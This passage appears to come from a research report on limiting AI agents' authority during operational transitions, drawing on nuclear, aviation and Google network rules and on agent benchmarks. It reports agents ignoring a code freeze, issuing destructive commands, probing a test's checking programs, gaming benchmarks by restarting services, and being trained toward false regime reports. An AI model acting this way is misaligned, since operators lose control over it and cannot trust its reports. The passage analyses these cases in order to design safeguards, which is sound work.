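Planned transitions offer the best chance of a good handover, because the operator can join before anything changes. An operator who joins half an hour before a start-up can look at the column while it is still cold and idle. In an unplanned transition, the operator can start to understand the situation only after the transition is detected. With an 18-minute detection delay and 15 minutes to get a feel for the process, the operator would be ready after 33 minutes. In the earlier worked example, where each minute of waiting made the outcome worse, asking a person was worthwhile only if they answered within 15 minutes.

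The recipient also needs recent practice at the job. Drivers took over one second faster the second time, often in the same session, which suggests that even one rehearsal helps. For rare transitions, Bainbridge recommends simulators, or a short period of manual control in each shift. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she advises using it to teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. It might also be possible to check in advance whether someone is ready to take over. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues studied workload, fatigue and trust in the automation as predictors of how well people would take over in simulated air traffic control (*Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, 2024). An agent could use such measures to choose between two engineers on call, or to ask for help before the only one available becomes overloaded.

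Automating less of the task also helps. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while pilots made the final decision on whether to release a weapon. The pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task than they did under full automation. Having one real decision to make may have kept them involved without overloading them, although releasing a weapon is an unusually clear choice.

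A request to "approve the start-up plan" is much harder to judge, because the plan contains dozens of decisions and depends on facts the operator may not have. Before starting the feed pump at Texas City, an agent could instead have asked the operator to confirm that the outlet valve was open. The operator could have answered in seconds by looking at the valve, without first understanding everything the agent had done.

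## Rules that already tie authority to the operating state

If people take over badly from automation and can't check everything an agent proposes, it helps to have limits that apply without anyone's approval. Nuclear plants, airlines and software companies already have rules that depend on the state of the system, written for human crews and ordinary programs. Most of these rules forbid one kind of action until certain conditions hold, or stop optional work while the crew is busy. Few reduce overall authority during a transition.

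### Numbered modes in nuclear plants

A US nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work and the limits the crew must respect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes model versions of them. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants (2021) divide the possible conditions of a reactor with fuel in it into six modes:

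| Mode | Name | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | Chain reaction sustaining itself or nearly so, power above 5% |
| 2 | Start-up | The same, with power at 5% or below |
| 3 | Hot standby | Chain reaction dying away, coolant at 350°F or above |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | The same, with coolant between 200°F and 350°F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | The same, with coolant at 200°F or below |
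| 6 | Refuelling | At least one bolt on the reactor vessel's lid not fully tightened |

(Individual plants may use other temperatures.)

The crew can tell which mode the plant is in from the state of the chain reaction, the power, the coolant temperature and the reactor vessel's bolts, so nobody has to judge whether the plant is "in transition". Each requirement names the modes in which it applies, and the same problem can require different responses in different modes. If the coolant pressure exceeds its safety limit in Mode 1 or 2, the crew has an hour to correct it and reach Mode 3. In Modes 3 to 5, the crew has five minutes to correct it, probably because a cooler vessel is more brittle.

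The most relevant rule covers moves from one mode to another. When equipment that the next mode requires is out of service, the crew may enter that mode only if the specifications allow operation in that mode indefinitely without the equipment, the plant has assessed and accepted the risk, or the specifications make an explicit exception. An overdue equipment test can also block the move. The rule never prevents a shutdown, so it mainly restricts moves towards power. The insurers' list of large losses supports this asymmetry, with 19 during start-up and none during planned shutdown.

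BP also required a review before start-ups at Texas City, and nobody carried it out. A nuclear plant's specifications are harder to skip because they are legally binding as part of its licence and NRC inspectors check how plants apply them. An operator of AI agents could go further and have software enforce such a rule. In a database migration, for example, the software could block the switch to reading from the new store unless a comparison of the two stores had succeeded within the last hour.

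The nuclear rule was stricter until the early 2000s. Many individual requirements had exceptions, but the rule had no general option to assess the risk. The industry complained that minor repairs were delaying start-ups. NRC (2002) proposed letting plants move up after a risk assessment if they were likely to finish the repair within the time the specifications already allowed, and the NRC later made the change available to plants.

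Some equipment stayed under the old ban because it matters more in a transition than at full power. Certain accidents happen only at low power or are more likely there, and fewer safety systems may be available to deal with them. For example, a Westinghouse plant can't use the new option to enter any higher mode without a required emergency diesel generator. NRC used the risk it already accepted at full power as the benchmark. If a broken system adds risk faster in a transitional mode than it would in Mode 1, the plant may not enter that mode until the system is working again.

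The added probability of core damage from one such move is:

added probability = (R₁ − R₀) × d

Here R₁ is the yearly frequency of core damage with the equipment out of service, R₀ is the frequency with it working, and *d* is how long the plant runs without it, in years. Suppose losing the equipment raises the frequency from 2 to 12 in 100,000 per year, and the repair takes three days. The added probability of core damage is about one in 1.2 million. US plants averaged 2.1 start-ups a year at the time, so a plant that ran without the equipment for three days at every start-up would raise its yearly risk by about 9%.

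The NRC relied on qualitative assessments by groups of plant owners rather than calculating the effect of its own proposal in this way, so the change provides little evidence of how many accidents the stricter rule had prevented. The NRC also said that starting up with broken equipment should remain the exception.

The specifications also cover the case where a requirement is not met and no other remedy applies. The crew must begin to act within an hour and reach Mode 3 within 7 hours, Mode 4 within 13 and Mode 5 within 37, unless they fix the problem first. This response is itself a series of transitions, and completing all of them can be a mistake. NRC (2007) concluded that cold shutdown is not always the least risky end point, and proposed stopping at hot shutdown for some failures at plants built by Babcock & Wilcox. In its evaluation of the owners' case, NRC lists two aims, which are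 to avoid the risk of unnecessary cooling operations and to save the time that plants lose by cooling down and heating up again. An agent told to "go to a safe state" needs similar guidance on where to stop, because the most thorough shutdown may add transitions without making the system safer.

### The sterile cockpit rule

US regulations set a simpler rule for airline crews: during critical phases of flight, they may do only what safe operation requires. They may not eat meals, read unrelated publications or hold nonessential conversations. The regulations (eCFR) define these phases as taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. According to *The Sterile Cockpit* (Sumwalt, 1993), the Federal Aviation Administration introduced the rule in 1981 after dozens of accidents in which crews had been busy with something unrelated to flying. Some had forgotten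 to set the flaps before take-off or lower the landing gear before landing.

This rule leaves the pilots' authority over the aircraft intact but bars them for a few minutes from anything that flying doesn't require. An AI agent could likewise suspend optional background jobs during a transition, such as deleting unused files or adjusting servers to save money, and continue the work that the transition needs. In the expected-loss model, this restriction probably adds the least loss, because postponing an optional job loses almost nothing and needs nobody's attention. The agent could also hold back routine messages, which would help operators in a crowded control room.

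The evidence that the sterile cockpit rule works is thin. ASRS Directline, a bulletin of the system through which aviation staff report safety problems to NASA, credits the rule with reducing hazards from distraction, but in 1993 it also called for a fresh look at crews' discipline. Its article *The Sterile Cockpit* reviews 63 reports connected with violations. The aircraft strayed from its altitude in 48% of them and from its course in 14%, and another 14% involved errors on runways. Analysts had already marked these reports as relevant to the rule, so they show what can happen when crews break it, but not how often crews do so or whether violations have become rarer.

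A later issue of ASRS Directline describes a NASA review of accidents that investigators had attributed to crew error. Nearly half of those accidents involved interruptions, distractions or preoccupation with one task. The rule can't prevent all of these, since a pilot absorbed in a necessary checklist is still obeying it.

The review of the 63 reports found that most violations were unintentional. A software agent doesn't have to remember the rule, because a scheduler can switch off its background jobs when a transition begins.

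### Code freezes and the backlog they create

Companies often declare a code freeze for periods when an outage would be unusually damaging. An agent can ignore a freeze that exists only as an instruction, as Replit's agent did. A more general objection is that freezes make software less reliable even when everyone obeys them.

In *Move Fast to Unbreak Things*, Brush (2020) compares a development team to a tap that produces changes at a fairly constant rate. If a company releases them more slowly, they pile up, which Brush argues makes the system more likely to break. The argument covers extra reviews and approvals as well as freezes, so it applies to any rule that makes an agent wait for a person.

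Suppose a team finishes ten changes a day and each has a 1% chance of causing a fault. A ten-day freeze holds back 100 changes. If each change's risk doesn't depend on the others, the expected number of faults is one whether the team releases the changes daily or all at once. The freeze only delays any fault, and engineers have to search 100 changes for the cause instead of ten.

The backlog does more harm if changes can interact. Ten daily releases of ten changes each contain 450 pairs of changes that go live together (45 per release). A single release of 100 changes contains 4,950 pairs, or 11 times as many. Not every pair is dangerous, but engineers can't test them all.

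Delaying releases can also make parts of a system incompatible with each other. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) describes an outage of Google's payments system in March 2022. Engineers removed a database field after deleting every use of it from the code. But one part of the system received new releases so slowly that its live version still used the field, and customers couldn't complete payments. The paper recommends frequent releases with proper testing. The outage is good evidence against releasing one component slowly, but freezing every component at once would not have created the same mismatch while the freeze lasted.

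Defenders of freezes can reply that the timing of faults matters as well as their number. If an outage costs ten times as much in a holiday sales week as in an ordinary one, moving the expected fault to the following week cuts the loss by 90%. The backlog would have to make the later release ten times as harmful to cancel the benefit.

The team can also release the backlog gradually. If it releases 20 changes a day while 10 new ones arrive, it needs 10 days to clear a backlog of 100. This keeps each release fairly small but extends the delay and gives components more time to get out of sync.

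For an agent, the length of the transition matters most. Holding back optional changes during a two-hour migration would delay two or three of the team's changes. Holding them back during a migration that pauses for weeks between steps would create the backlog that Brush describes. Treating every routine hardware repair as a transition would do the same. Urgent security patches need an exception in either case.

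### How CAPA controls changes to Google's networks

As an alternative to stopping all changes for a fixed period, Google uses CAPA ("containment and prevention architecture"), a layer of software between its cluster networks and the programs that plan changes to them. CAPA lets changes go ahead at any time if the network can tolerate them. Liu and colleagues explain that engineers already knew the good practices, but the network's availability depended on everyone following them. Access controls now block the planning programs from changing the network except through CAPA, so it is an external limit that would apply to an AI agent as much as to an ordinary script.

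Take a program that adds capacity to a cluster's border router, which connects it to the wider network. The router has four parts that can work independently. The change goes through these steps:

1. The program asks CAPA to drain one part, which means moving traffic away from it.
2. CAPA checks that the program has permission, and that the request is within the rate limits for that part, the cluster, the region and the whole fleet.
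3. CAPA checks the network's health, including whether enough capacity would remain.
4. CAPA drains the part in stages and keeps checking. If a check fails before the drain is complete, it can put the traffic back automatically.
5. The program changes the configuration. CAPA refuses this step if the equipment still carries traffic.
6. The program asks CAPA to return the part to service, then starts on the next one.

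Draining equipment before changing it means that a bad change usually breaks something nobody is using. The rate limits give engineers time to notice a problem before it spreads. One possible policy requires 15 minutes between operations on the four parts of a border router, so a faulty change would take at least 45 minutes to reach all four.

Most sections of the network have four independent parts and need three to carry the traffic, so one is spare. If a program drains one part, CAPA's capacity check blocks requests to drain another until the first returns. It also blocks planned work if a part fails by itself, because the spare capacity is gone. Programs therefore lose authority during an unplanned transition, even if nothing identifies it as one.

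Frequent hardware repairs don't keep programs restricted all the time, because CAPA responds to how much capacity an operation uses. A small repair is more likely than a large one to leave room for other work.

CAPA monitors two kinds of health signal. Measures of what users experience, such as lost packets, can detect almost any fault, but only after it has done harm. Measures from inside the network can give earlier warning, but spare capacity is the only one that Liu and colleagues have found useful for every kind of operation.

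The rules have exceptions. CAPA usually doesn't require a drain before changing the only switch that serves a rack, because a mistake there affects only a few machines and many racks have no second switch. Google also keeps separate emergency tools for outages in which CAPA may not work. People rarely use these tools, so bugs are more likely to surface in an emergency. To reduce that risk, Google regularly tests them on a smaller scale.

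In one case, a bug changed the intended configuration of every cluster in the world. Automation detected the difference and began a huge number of operations to reconfigure all the switches. CAPA let only a few through, on drained equipment, and alerted engineers to the growing backlog. In another case, a program meant to retire switches in one block requested to retire switches in several. CAPA rejected the request because some of them were still carrying traffic. CAPA's checks did not depend on either program detecting its own mistake, which is the main advantage of an external limit over an agent's own restraint.

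### CAPA's results

Liu and colleagues counted incidents in which a management operation caused a cluster network to lose at least 5% of test packets for at least five minutes. They divided the totals by the number of switches, because a larger fleet undergoes more operations, and set the 2018 values to one:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1.00 | 2.36 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
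| Total duration | 1.00 | 5.96 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

From 2018 to 2022, incidents fell by 73% and their total duration by 82%. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to CAPA because it was Google's main investment in reliability over those years. Google had no control group, because its customers would not have accepted an experiment that left some networks unprotected, and severe outages are so rare that a trial would have taken years. Google also introduced CAPA's features gradually, which prevents a clear before-and-after comparison.

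One outage in 2019 accounts for 73% of the duration over the whole period. It doesn't inflate the 82% figure, which compares 2018 with 2022. But by a rough calculation, the 2019 duration without that outage would have been about a third of the 2018 value. That would make 2018 the unusually bad year, and part of the later fall could be a return to normal. The incident counts are stronger evidence because they stayed between 0.23 and 0.28 for three years in a row. They are still weaker than they look, because one outage that hits several clusters counts as several incidents.

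Liu and colleagues also reviewed every outage from 2018 to 2022 that an operation had triggered and that was serious enough to count. They judged that CAPA either did or would have prevented or reduced 84% of them:

| Protection | Share of outages where it applied |
|---|---|
| Rate limits, monitoring and stopping on bad signals | 74% |
| Protected spare capacity | 47% |
| Backup routes to the wider network | 21% |
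| Keeping failures within one part of the system | 11% |

More than one protection could apply to an outage. Liu and colleagues don't give the number of outages, but 19 is the smallest total that fits all the percentages, and 16 of 19 is 84%. If that is the total, the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 97%. The people who built CAPA made these judgements themselves, knowing how each outage had unfolded. Engineers eventually reproduce an outage's conditions in a test environment and check that the new safeguard works, which reduces the risk of wishful thinking to some extent.

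CAPA did not fully prevent some outages. In one, technicians disconnected cables that were still carrying traffic, which no software rule could stop. In another, a bug in the draining process withdrew routes before the traffic had moved, and the network lost packets intermittently for seven minutes. In a third, CAPA was monitoring capacity, but its calculation was wrong for links of different speeds, so it missed the congestion.

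Another incident shows how a health check can fail by losing its own data. A program mistakenly retired many live switches. The machines that sent the test packets were behind those switches, so their monitoring programs disappeared too, and the network appeared to have no packet loss. CAPA would now block the operation because the switches had not been drained. An AI agent should therefore treat missing data as a reason to stop.

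Liu and colleagues did not evaluate how much CAPA slowed operations, so their figures can't be used to answer Brush's objection. They acknowledge that strict rate limits can delay important updates, and that a program that requests several drains at once can block itself and other programs until a person intervenes. Customers may use the spare capacity for low-priority traffic, and some complain when maintenance interrupts it.

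### Why automatic responses stay fast

CAPA restricts planned changes but lets the network's control software reroute traffic at full speed when a link or switch fails. Liu and colleagues considered slowing rerouting too, because several incidents had involved bad routing updates that spread quickly. They decided against it because customers lose packets until the network routes around a broken link, while a planned upgrade can usually wait.

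By one estimate, a group of clusters can be out of service for only about four minutes a month, which would almost certainly be too short for a person to intervene. (The source gives the target as 99.9% availability, but that would allow about 43 minutes, and four minutes corresponds to 99.99%.) In the expected-loss model, the loss from waiting is small for the upgrade and very large for the reroute, even if both happen in the same unstable hour.

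Google instead limits how far a mistake can spread. It bars each cluster's control software from changing other clusters, so a bad automatic response should damage one cluster at most. A few kinds of message, such as those announcing routes to the wider network, must still cross between clusters, and Google has added backup routes in case those messages fail. The limit AWS placed on its health checks after the October 2025 outage follows the same idea.

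One of Google's automatic systems reduces its own authority in an abnormal state. If a large number of switches stop responding, the routing software stops changing routes, because the switches may have lost contact with the controller while still forwarding traffic. In that case, routing around them would overload the few that still respond.

A rule that stops routing software from setting new routes when it loses its connection to switches is close to the proposal for AI agents, and it has gone wrong at least once. A faulty configuration left many switches in an unhealthy state. The routing software treated their missing responses as a lost connection and stopped setting new routes. Engineers had to find an emergency override to restart the switches because the normal tools for draining them were unavailable. Pausing would have been sensible if the connection had been lost, but the unhealthy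 switches produced the same signal. If an agent had a similar rule, people would need a way to release it that didn't depend on the failed system.

### Automating the transition

Some plants are instead giving automation more of the work during transitions. Under the ISA-106 standard, a program can run the whole procedure step by step. State-based control, a closely related method, changes which actions the control system permits when a unit enters a new state. Both methods fix in advance what a program may do.

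The case for this is plausible, but much of the public evidence comes from suppliers. Siemens' systems for moving plants between operating modes are only forecast, and Honeywell's control room at Borouge is a pilot. The AI controller at ENEOS has been in real operation for years, but that record may not include start-ups, and the published account doesn't compare accidents under AI and human control.

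Google's capacity expansions are a better-documented example of an automated transition. A program forecasts demand, orders equipment once a person has approved the purchase, sends wiring instructions to technicians, and then reconfigures the border router part by part through CAPA. The program is allowed to run the whole transition without a person approving each drain because CAPA can block any step.

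Walcer and colleagues recommend automating recovery as well, when a clear signal identifies the failure. They cite a March 2023 outage in which several network devices failed almost simultaneously, causing six days of disruption. They argue that an automatic remedy could shorten such outages, and that engineers can sometimes look for the cause afterwards. However, they describe a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016 in which a risky attempt to reduce the load caused further failures. They now advise testing recovery methods before an emergency and preparing a simple way to reverse any risky change.

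Their rule for choosing a remedy also ties authority to the state of the system, but it can increase authority as conditions get worse. The risk of the remedy should match the severity of the outage, and if everything is already broken, engineers may decide to bypass standard procedures. An agent following the same rule would have to judge severity correctly, because it would have the most authority when its information was probably least reliable. A safer version would let the agent use a few drastic remedies that people had already tested, and only after a separate monitoring system had confirmed that the service was down.

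## Experiments with AI agents on noticing change and holding back

Unlike a safeguard such as CAPA, which works whatever the agent decides, regime-awareness depends on the agent's own judgement. The experiments described here measure skills the agent would need, mostly in simulators and small test systems. None of them tests that judgement directly by comparing how much the same agent holds back during transitions and in the steady state.

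### Noticing a change in the middle of a task

Unlike most tests of AI agents, Gaia2, a benchmark first published in *ARE* (2025), lets the environment change while the model is thinking. The agent operates a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, where time keeps passing and messages arrive during the task. In one task, the agent arranges to view a property with a friend and must update the calendar if the friend suggests another time.

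Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, report scores for models released up to 2025. The most useful comparison is between three settings of GPT-5, which differ in how long the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Adapts to a change | Asks about an unclear request | Acts on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 19.2% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Low | 30.2% | 39.6% | 2.3% |
| High | 40.4% | 51.9% | 0.0% |

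More reasoning made GPT-5 better at adapting and asking questions but worse at meeting deadlines. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was thinking, its score on timed tasks at high reasoning effort rose from zero to 34.4%. An agent running a system in transition may need to be both careful and quick, as at Geismar, where it would have had three minutes.

The adaptation scores don't measure noticing on its own. The simulator notifies the agent of important events, so many failures must come from handling a known change badly. GPT-5 at high effort also failed 31% of the multi-step tasks that test only whether an agent can carry out instructions. *DynaWeave* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, pairing a static and a changing version of the same task. It also lists newer tests, such as ClawArena, which tests whether agents revise their beliefs as evidence changes. Much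 stronger models have since come out, so Gaia2's scores are a better guide to which skills are hard than to what agents can do now.

A change can also happen after the agent has last looked. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied this with 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. For example, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and proposes to put it into use, but another program changes the record before the command takes effect. The command is unsafe if the snapshot has now failed validation, but still safe if only an audit number has changed. The experiment pairs each dangerous change with a harmless one in this way.

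Three small open models made 3,456 proposals. Among the models that never declined to act, 41.7% of proposals would have been unsafe to carry out. The models' stated confidence hardly distinguished safe proposals from unsafe ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the small models scored between 0.40 and 0.57, and two larger models scored 0.49 and 0.53. The models often had no way to detect the change, so even a much stronger model might do little better.

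Declining to act didn't help much either. In a repeat of the experiment, the models that never declined had an unsafe rate of 41.7%. The model Phi-4-mini declined 13.9% of the time, and its unsafe rate was 5.8 percentage points lower. Declining at random equally often would have produced the same reduction (13.9% of 41.7 is 5.8), so an agent that declines more often isn't necessarily better at recognizing when acting is unsafe.

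### Repairing live systems

Several benchmarks test whether an agent can diagnose and repair a fault introduced into a running service. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 such problems. Of these, 34 come from two earlier benchmarks, ITBench and AIOpsLab, and 13 involve kinds of failure that those benchmarks lack. Clark, Su and colleagues tested Stratus, an agent built for operations, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

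| Agent and model | Repaired, quiet system | Repaired, with disturbances | Diagnosed and repaired, older problems | Diagnosed and repaired, new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 57.8% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.5% | 10.3% |

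(The last two columns are for quiet systems.)

The disturbances are brief events that correct themselves, such as an unrelated program restarting, and they made every agent worse at diagnosis. Agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were pursuing. The new failures include metastable ones, in which an overload continues after its trigger is gone. No agent identified both interacting causes in any of these.

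Stratus had the best repair rate, which Clark and colleagues attribute to its ability to undo a failed repair and try again. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, describes the underlying safety property, "transactional no-regression", as a form of rollback. The evidence that this ability helps is thin. With the same model, Stratus beat Claude Code by three percentage points in a quiet system but trailed it by 15 when there were disturbances. The two agents differ in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't include Stratus with its undo function switched off. The agent also has to recognise that a change was bad before undoing it, which is harder when unrelated things are going wrong.

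Agents often repaired a fault they had misunderstood. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5% of the failures in quiet systems but correctly diagnosed and repaired only 54.8%, so about 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. A rule that forbade action until the agent had found the cause would have prevented those repairs. But Stratus averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. Each attempt changes a live system, and the success rates don't measure any damage the attempts cause.

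Benchmarks can also reward bad habits. Clark and colleagues note that an agent could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by restarting programs until the alert cleared, without fixing the defect. In a real service, each restart would be a new transition.

### When doing nothing would have been better

Few benchmarks measure what happens if the agent does nothing. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SRE-Marathon* by repeating each run without an agent. They injected about 60 faults an hour into three applications, some through ordinary code and configuration changes, and called on the agent every two minutes. About six faults were active at any time. They compared how many customer requests failed or were slow with and without the agent.

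Four of the nine AI agents made service much worse when they used the model Kimi K2.5, with degradation at 124% to 151% of its level without an agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four reduced degradation to between 77% and 94% of that level. Holding back would therefore have been the better policy only with Kimi K2.5, although the agents' software and tools were the same with both models.

Some of these differences may be chance. An agent called ORBIT apparently never intervened, because its share of badly aimed actions is undefined, yet it scored 93% with one model and 99% with the other. Differences of about seven percentage points therefore mean little, but 151% is well outside that range. Each agent and model faced only one schedule of faults per application.

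Tian and colleagues also recorded how many actions fell outside the services that the incident affected. When the ReAct agent used GPT-5.6 Luna, 35% of its actions fell outside them, and degradation stayed at 101%. The agent with the worst degradation, 151%, took only 1.5% of its actions outside the affected services, so confining it to them would have stopped almost none of its actions. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test environment.

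Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes, and no agent repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they ended. As faults accumulated, the agents reported more but acted only slightly more. ReAct with Kimi K2.5, for example, went from about 4 reporting calls per turn to about 36. The agents may have run out of time rather than held back out of caution, because each turn lasted at most 110 seconds. Neither model tested is among the strongest now available.

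Agents also tend to leave a transition unfinished. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 pairings of agent and model on 12 tasks, including recovering a failed disk array and setting up a storage cluster. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up. A system that works but still contains temporary settings and leftover files looks steady from outside, so an agent that regained full authority when the service recovered would often regain it before the transition was over.

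The agents in *InfraBench* had complete control of their machines. A language model later reviewed their 16,511 commands and flagged 27 as dangerous, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to inspect the test's checking programs. The flagged commands appeared in at most about 4% of the roughly 648 attempts. At that rate, a company running 50 such jobs a day could have up to two a day that include a dangerous command.

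### How often a coding agent stops to ask

The best data on agents limiting themselves in ordinary use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, which writes and runs software for its users. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

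The reasons for stopping matter more for regime-awareness than the totals do. By Claude's own classification, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for passwords or access, and only 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting. An unusual system state was not among the common reasons listed.

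Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Asking more often on complex tasks is also different from asking more often on dangerous ones, since deleting a live database takes one short command, while redesigning a website is complex but usually harmless. A useful study would compare how often an agent asked before actions that later caused trouble with how often it asked before similar actions that didn't.

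External limits also affect these numbers. By default, Claude Code needs permission to run commands or edit files, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry. New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work, and argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Monitoring and interrupting may suit software that people can test before release, but they are much less useful for an action that takes effect at once and can't be reversed.

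Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude judged 0.8% to be irreversible. If this is roughly right, a rule requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt a person about once in every 125 actions. But Claude could see only the context around each action, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, so the share could be quite different for an agent that runs a plant.

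### Training an agent to hold back

Developers could try to train restraint by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. For operations work, the training might go like this:

1. A simulator puts a system in some state, such as a half-finished migration, and gives the agent a task.
2. The agent reads the instruments, then acts, waits, moves to a safe holding point or asks a person.
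3. The simulator runs on long enough for any harm to appear.
4. A program scores the attempt, with credit for completed work, a penalty *L* for harm and a penalty *k* for each question.
5. The training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats from a new state.

If an action does harm with probability *p*, the agent scores best by asking whenever pL > k. This is the earlier test a > h + d + c, with *a* equal to *pL* and *k* covering the person's mistakes, the delay and the demand on their attention. If L = 100 and k = 2, the agent should ask when the risk of harm exceeds 2%. If actions do harm 0.5% of the time in the steady state and 5% in transitions, the agent learns to act alone in the steady state and ask during transitions.

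This score has no term for transitions. Rewarding the agent for holding back in every transition would be simpler, but the agent would then also learn to hold back in an overload, where waiting can do more harm than acting.

Outcomes are a noisy training signal because unsafe actions usually go well. If an action has a 5% risk of failure, an agent that doesn't ask first is still rewarded in 95 of every 100 attempts. Crews at Texas City had the same experience when they repeatedly overfilled the column during start-ups. A simulator can correct for this because it contains the system's true state. It can penalise the agent for acting when the safety conditions didn't hold, even if nothing broke.

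Training could go wrong if *k* is too small, because the agent would then ask all the time. At k = 0.4, it should ask whenever the risk exceeds 0.4%, and the steady-state risk is above that. The mix of training examples can have the same effect if the agent can't tell the regimes apart. If half the examples are transitions, the average risk is 2.75%, so the agent learns to always ask. But in a system that spends 5% of its time in transition, the average risk is about 0.7%, and such an agent would do better never to ask.

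An agent may also learn to rely on a surface cue. If every simulated transition has the word "maintenance" in its logs, the agent can score perfectly by watching for that word, and then miss a transition that nobody announced. One remedy, suggested by the harmless twins in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, is to include maintenance messages that don't affect the task and dangerous changes that are unannounced. *DynaWeave* also collects demonstrations of agents adapting to changes, which a model could imitate before learning by trial and error.

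If the agent's own report of the regime determines its permissions, a more serious problem is that training can reward false reports. Suppose only a fifth of the harm appears before the program scores the attempt. The expected penalty for acting alone in a transition is then 5% of 100, divided by five, or 1. That is less than the penalty of 2 for asking, so calling the transition "steady" earns a better score. The agent need not intend to deceive, because training strengthens whichever report scored best. To prevent this, developers could score the report separately against the simulator's true state and, in real use, let a separate detector set the permissions.

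Zheng and colleagues found a mild version of this weakness, caused by error rather than training. One of their safeguards blocked a command if the record's version number had changed since the agent read it. When the safeguard relied on the number the agent wrote down, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. The safeguard let no unsafe changes through when it used the system's own record of what the agent had read.

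Developers may be tempted to train agents on existing benchmarks. Froger and colleagues offer Gaia2 for training, and Tian and colleagues suggest their measurements could serve as training objectives. The choice of measurement would matter. The overall *SRE-Marathon* score rewards grouping alerts, finding causes and repairing faults, and it is halved if the agent attempts a forbidden operation. It does not penalize making the service worse, which is measured separately. An agent trained on the overall score alone would have reason to attempt more repairs regardless of side effects.

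### A mathematical guarantee for asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Trial and error has a more basic limit, because an agent can't learn about an irreversible mistake by making it on a real system. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to detect and avoid states they couldn't recover from, such as having pushed an object off a table, and to ask for help if they entered one. This reduced the need for human help compared with earlier methods. Asking for help after the mistake works for a fallen object, which someone can put back on the table, but not for a plant explosion.

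In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor before it acts. At each step the agent sees a situation, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step depends on its action. The product of these chances is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The aim is for regret to approach zero over time while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of steps.

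The main assumption is called local generalisation. If the mentor's action is right in one situation, using it in a similar situation costs little:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here *x* and *x′* are situations, π gives the mentor's action, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations. *L* is now a constant that limits how fast the cost can grow with distance.

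This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of steps can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. In their example, there are so many kinds of situation that the agent never asks about most of them and has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and these risks add up.

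They therefore also assume that the mentor follows one of a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and gives more weight to the policies that agree with the answer.
2. At other times it chooses a policy, with a preference for those with more weight, and looks at the action the policy recommends.
3. It finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
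4. If that situation is too different from the present one, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

Under these assumptions, regret approaches zero and questions become rarer. Regret is roughly proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of variables that describe a situation. The table shows these two terms after a million steps, without constants and logarithms, so it gives only a sense of scale.

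| Variables describing a situation | Share of steps with a question | Regret term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |
| 52, as in the Tennessee Eastman simulator | 94% | 0.88 |

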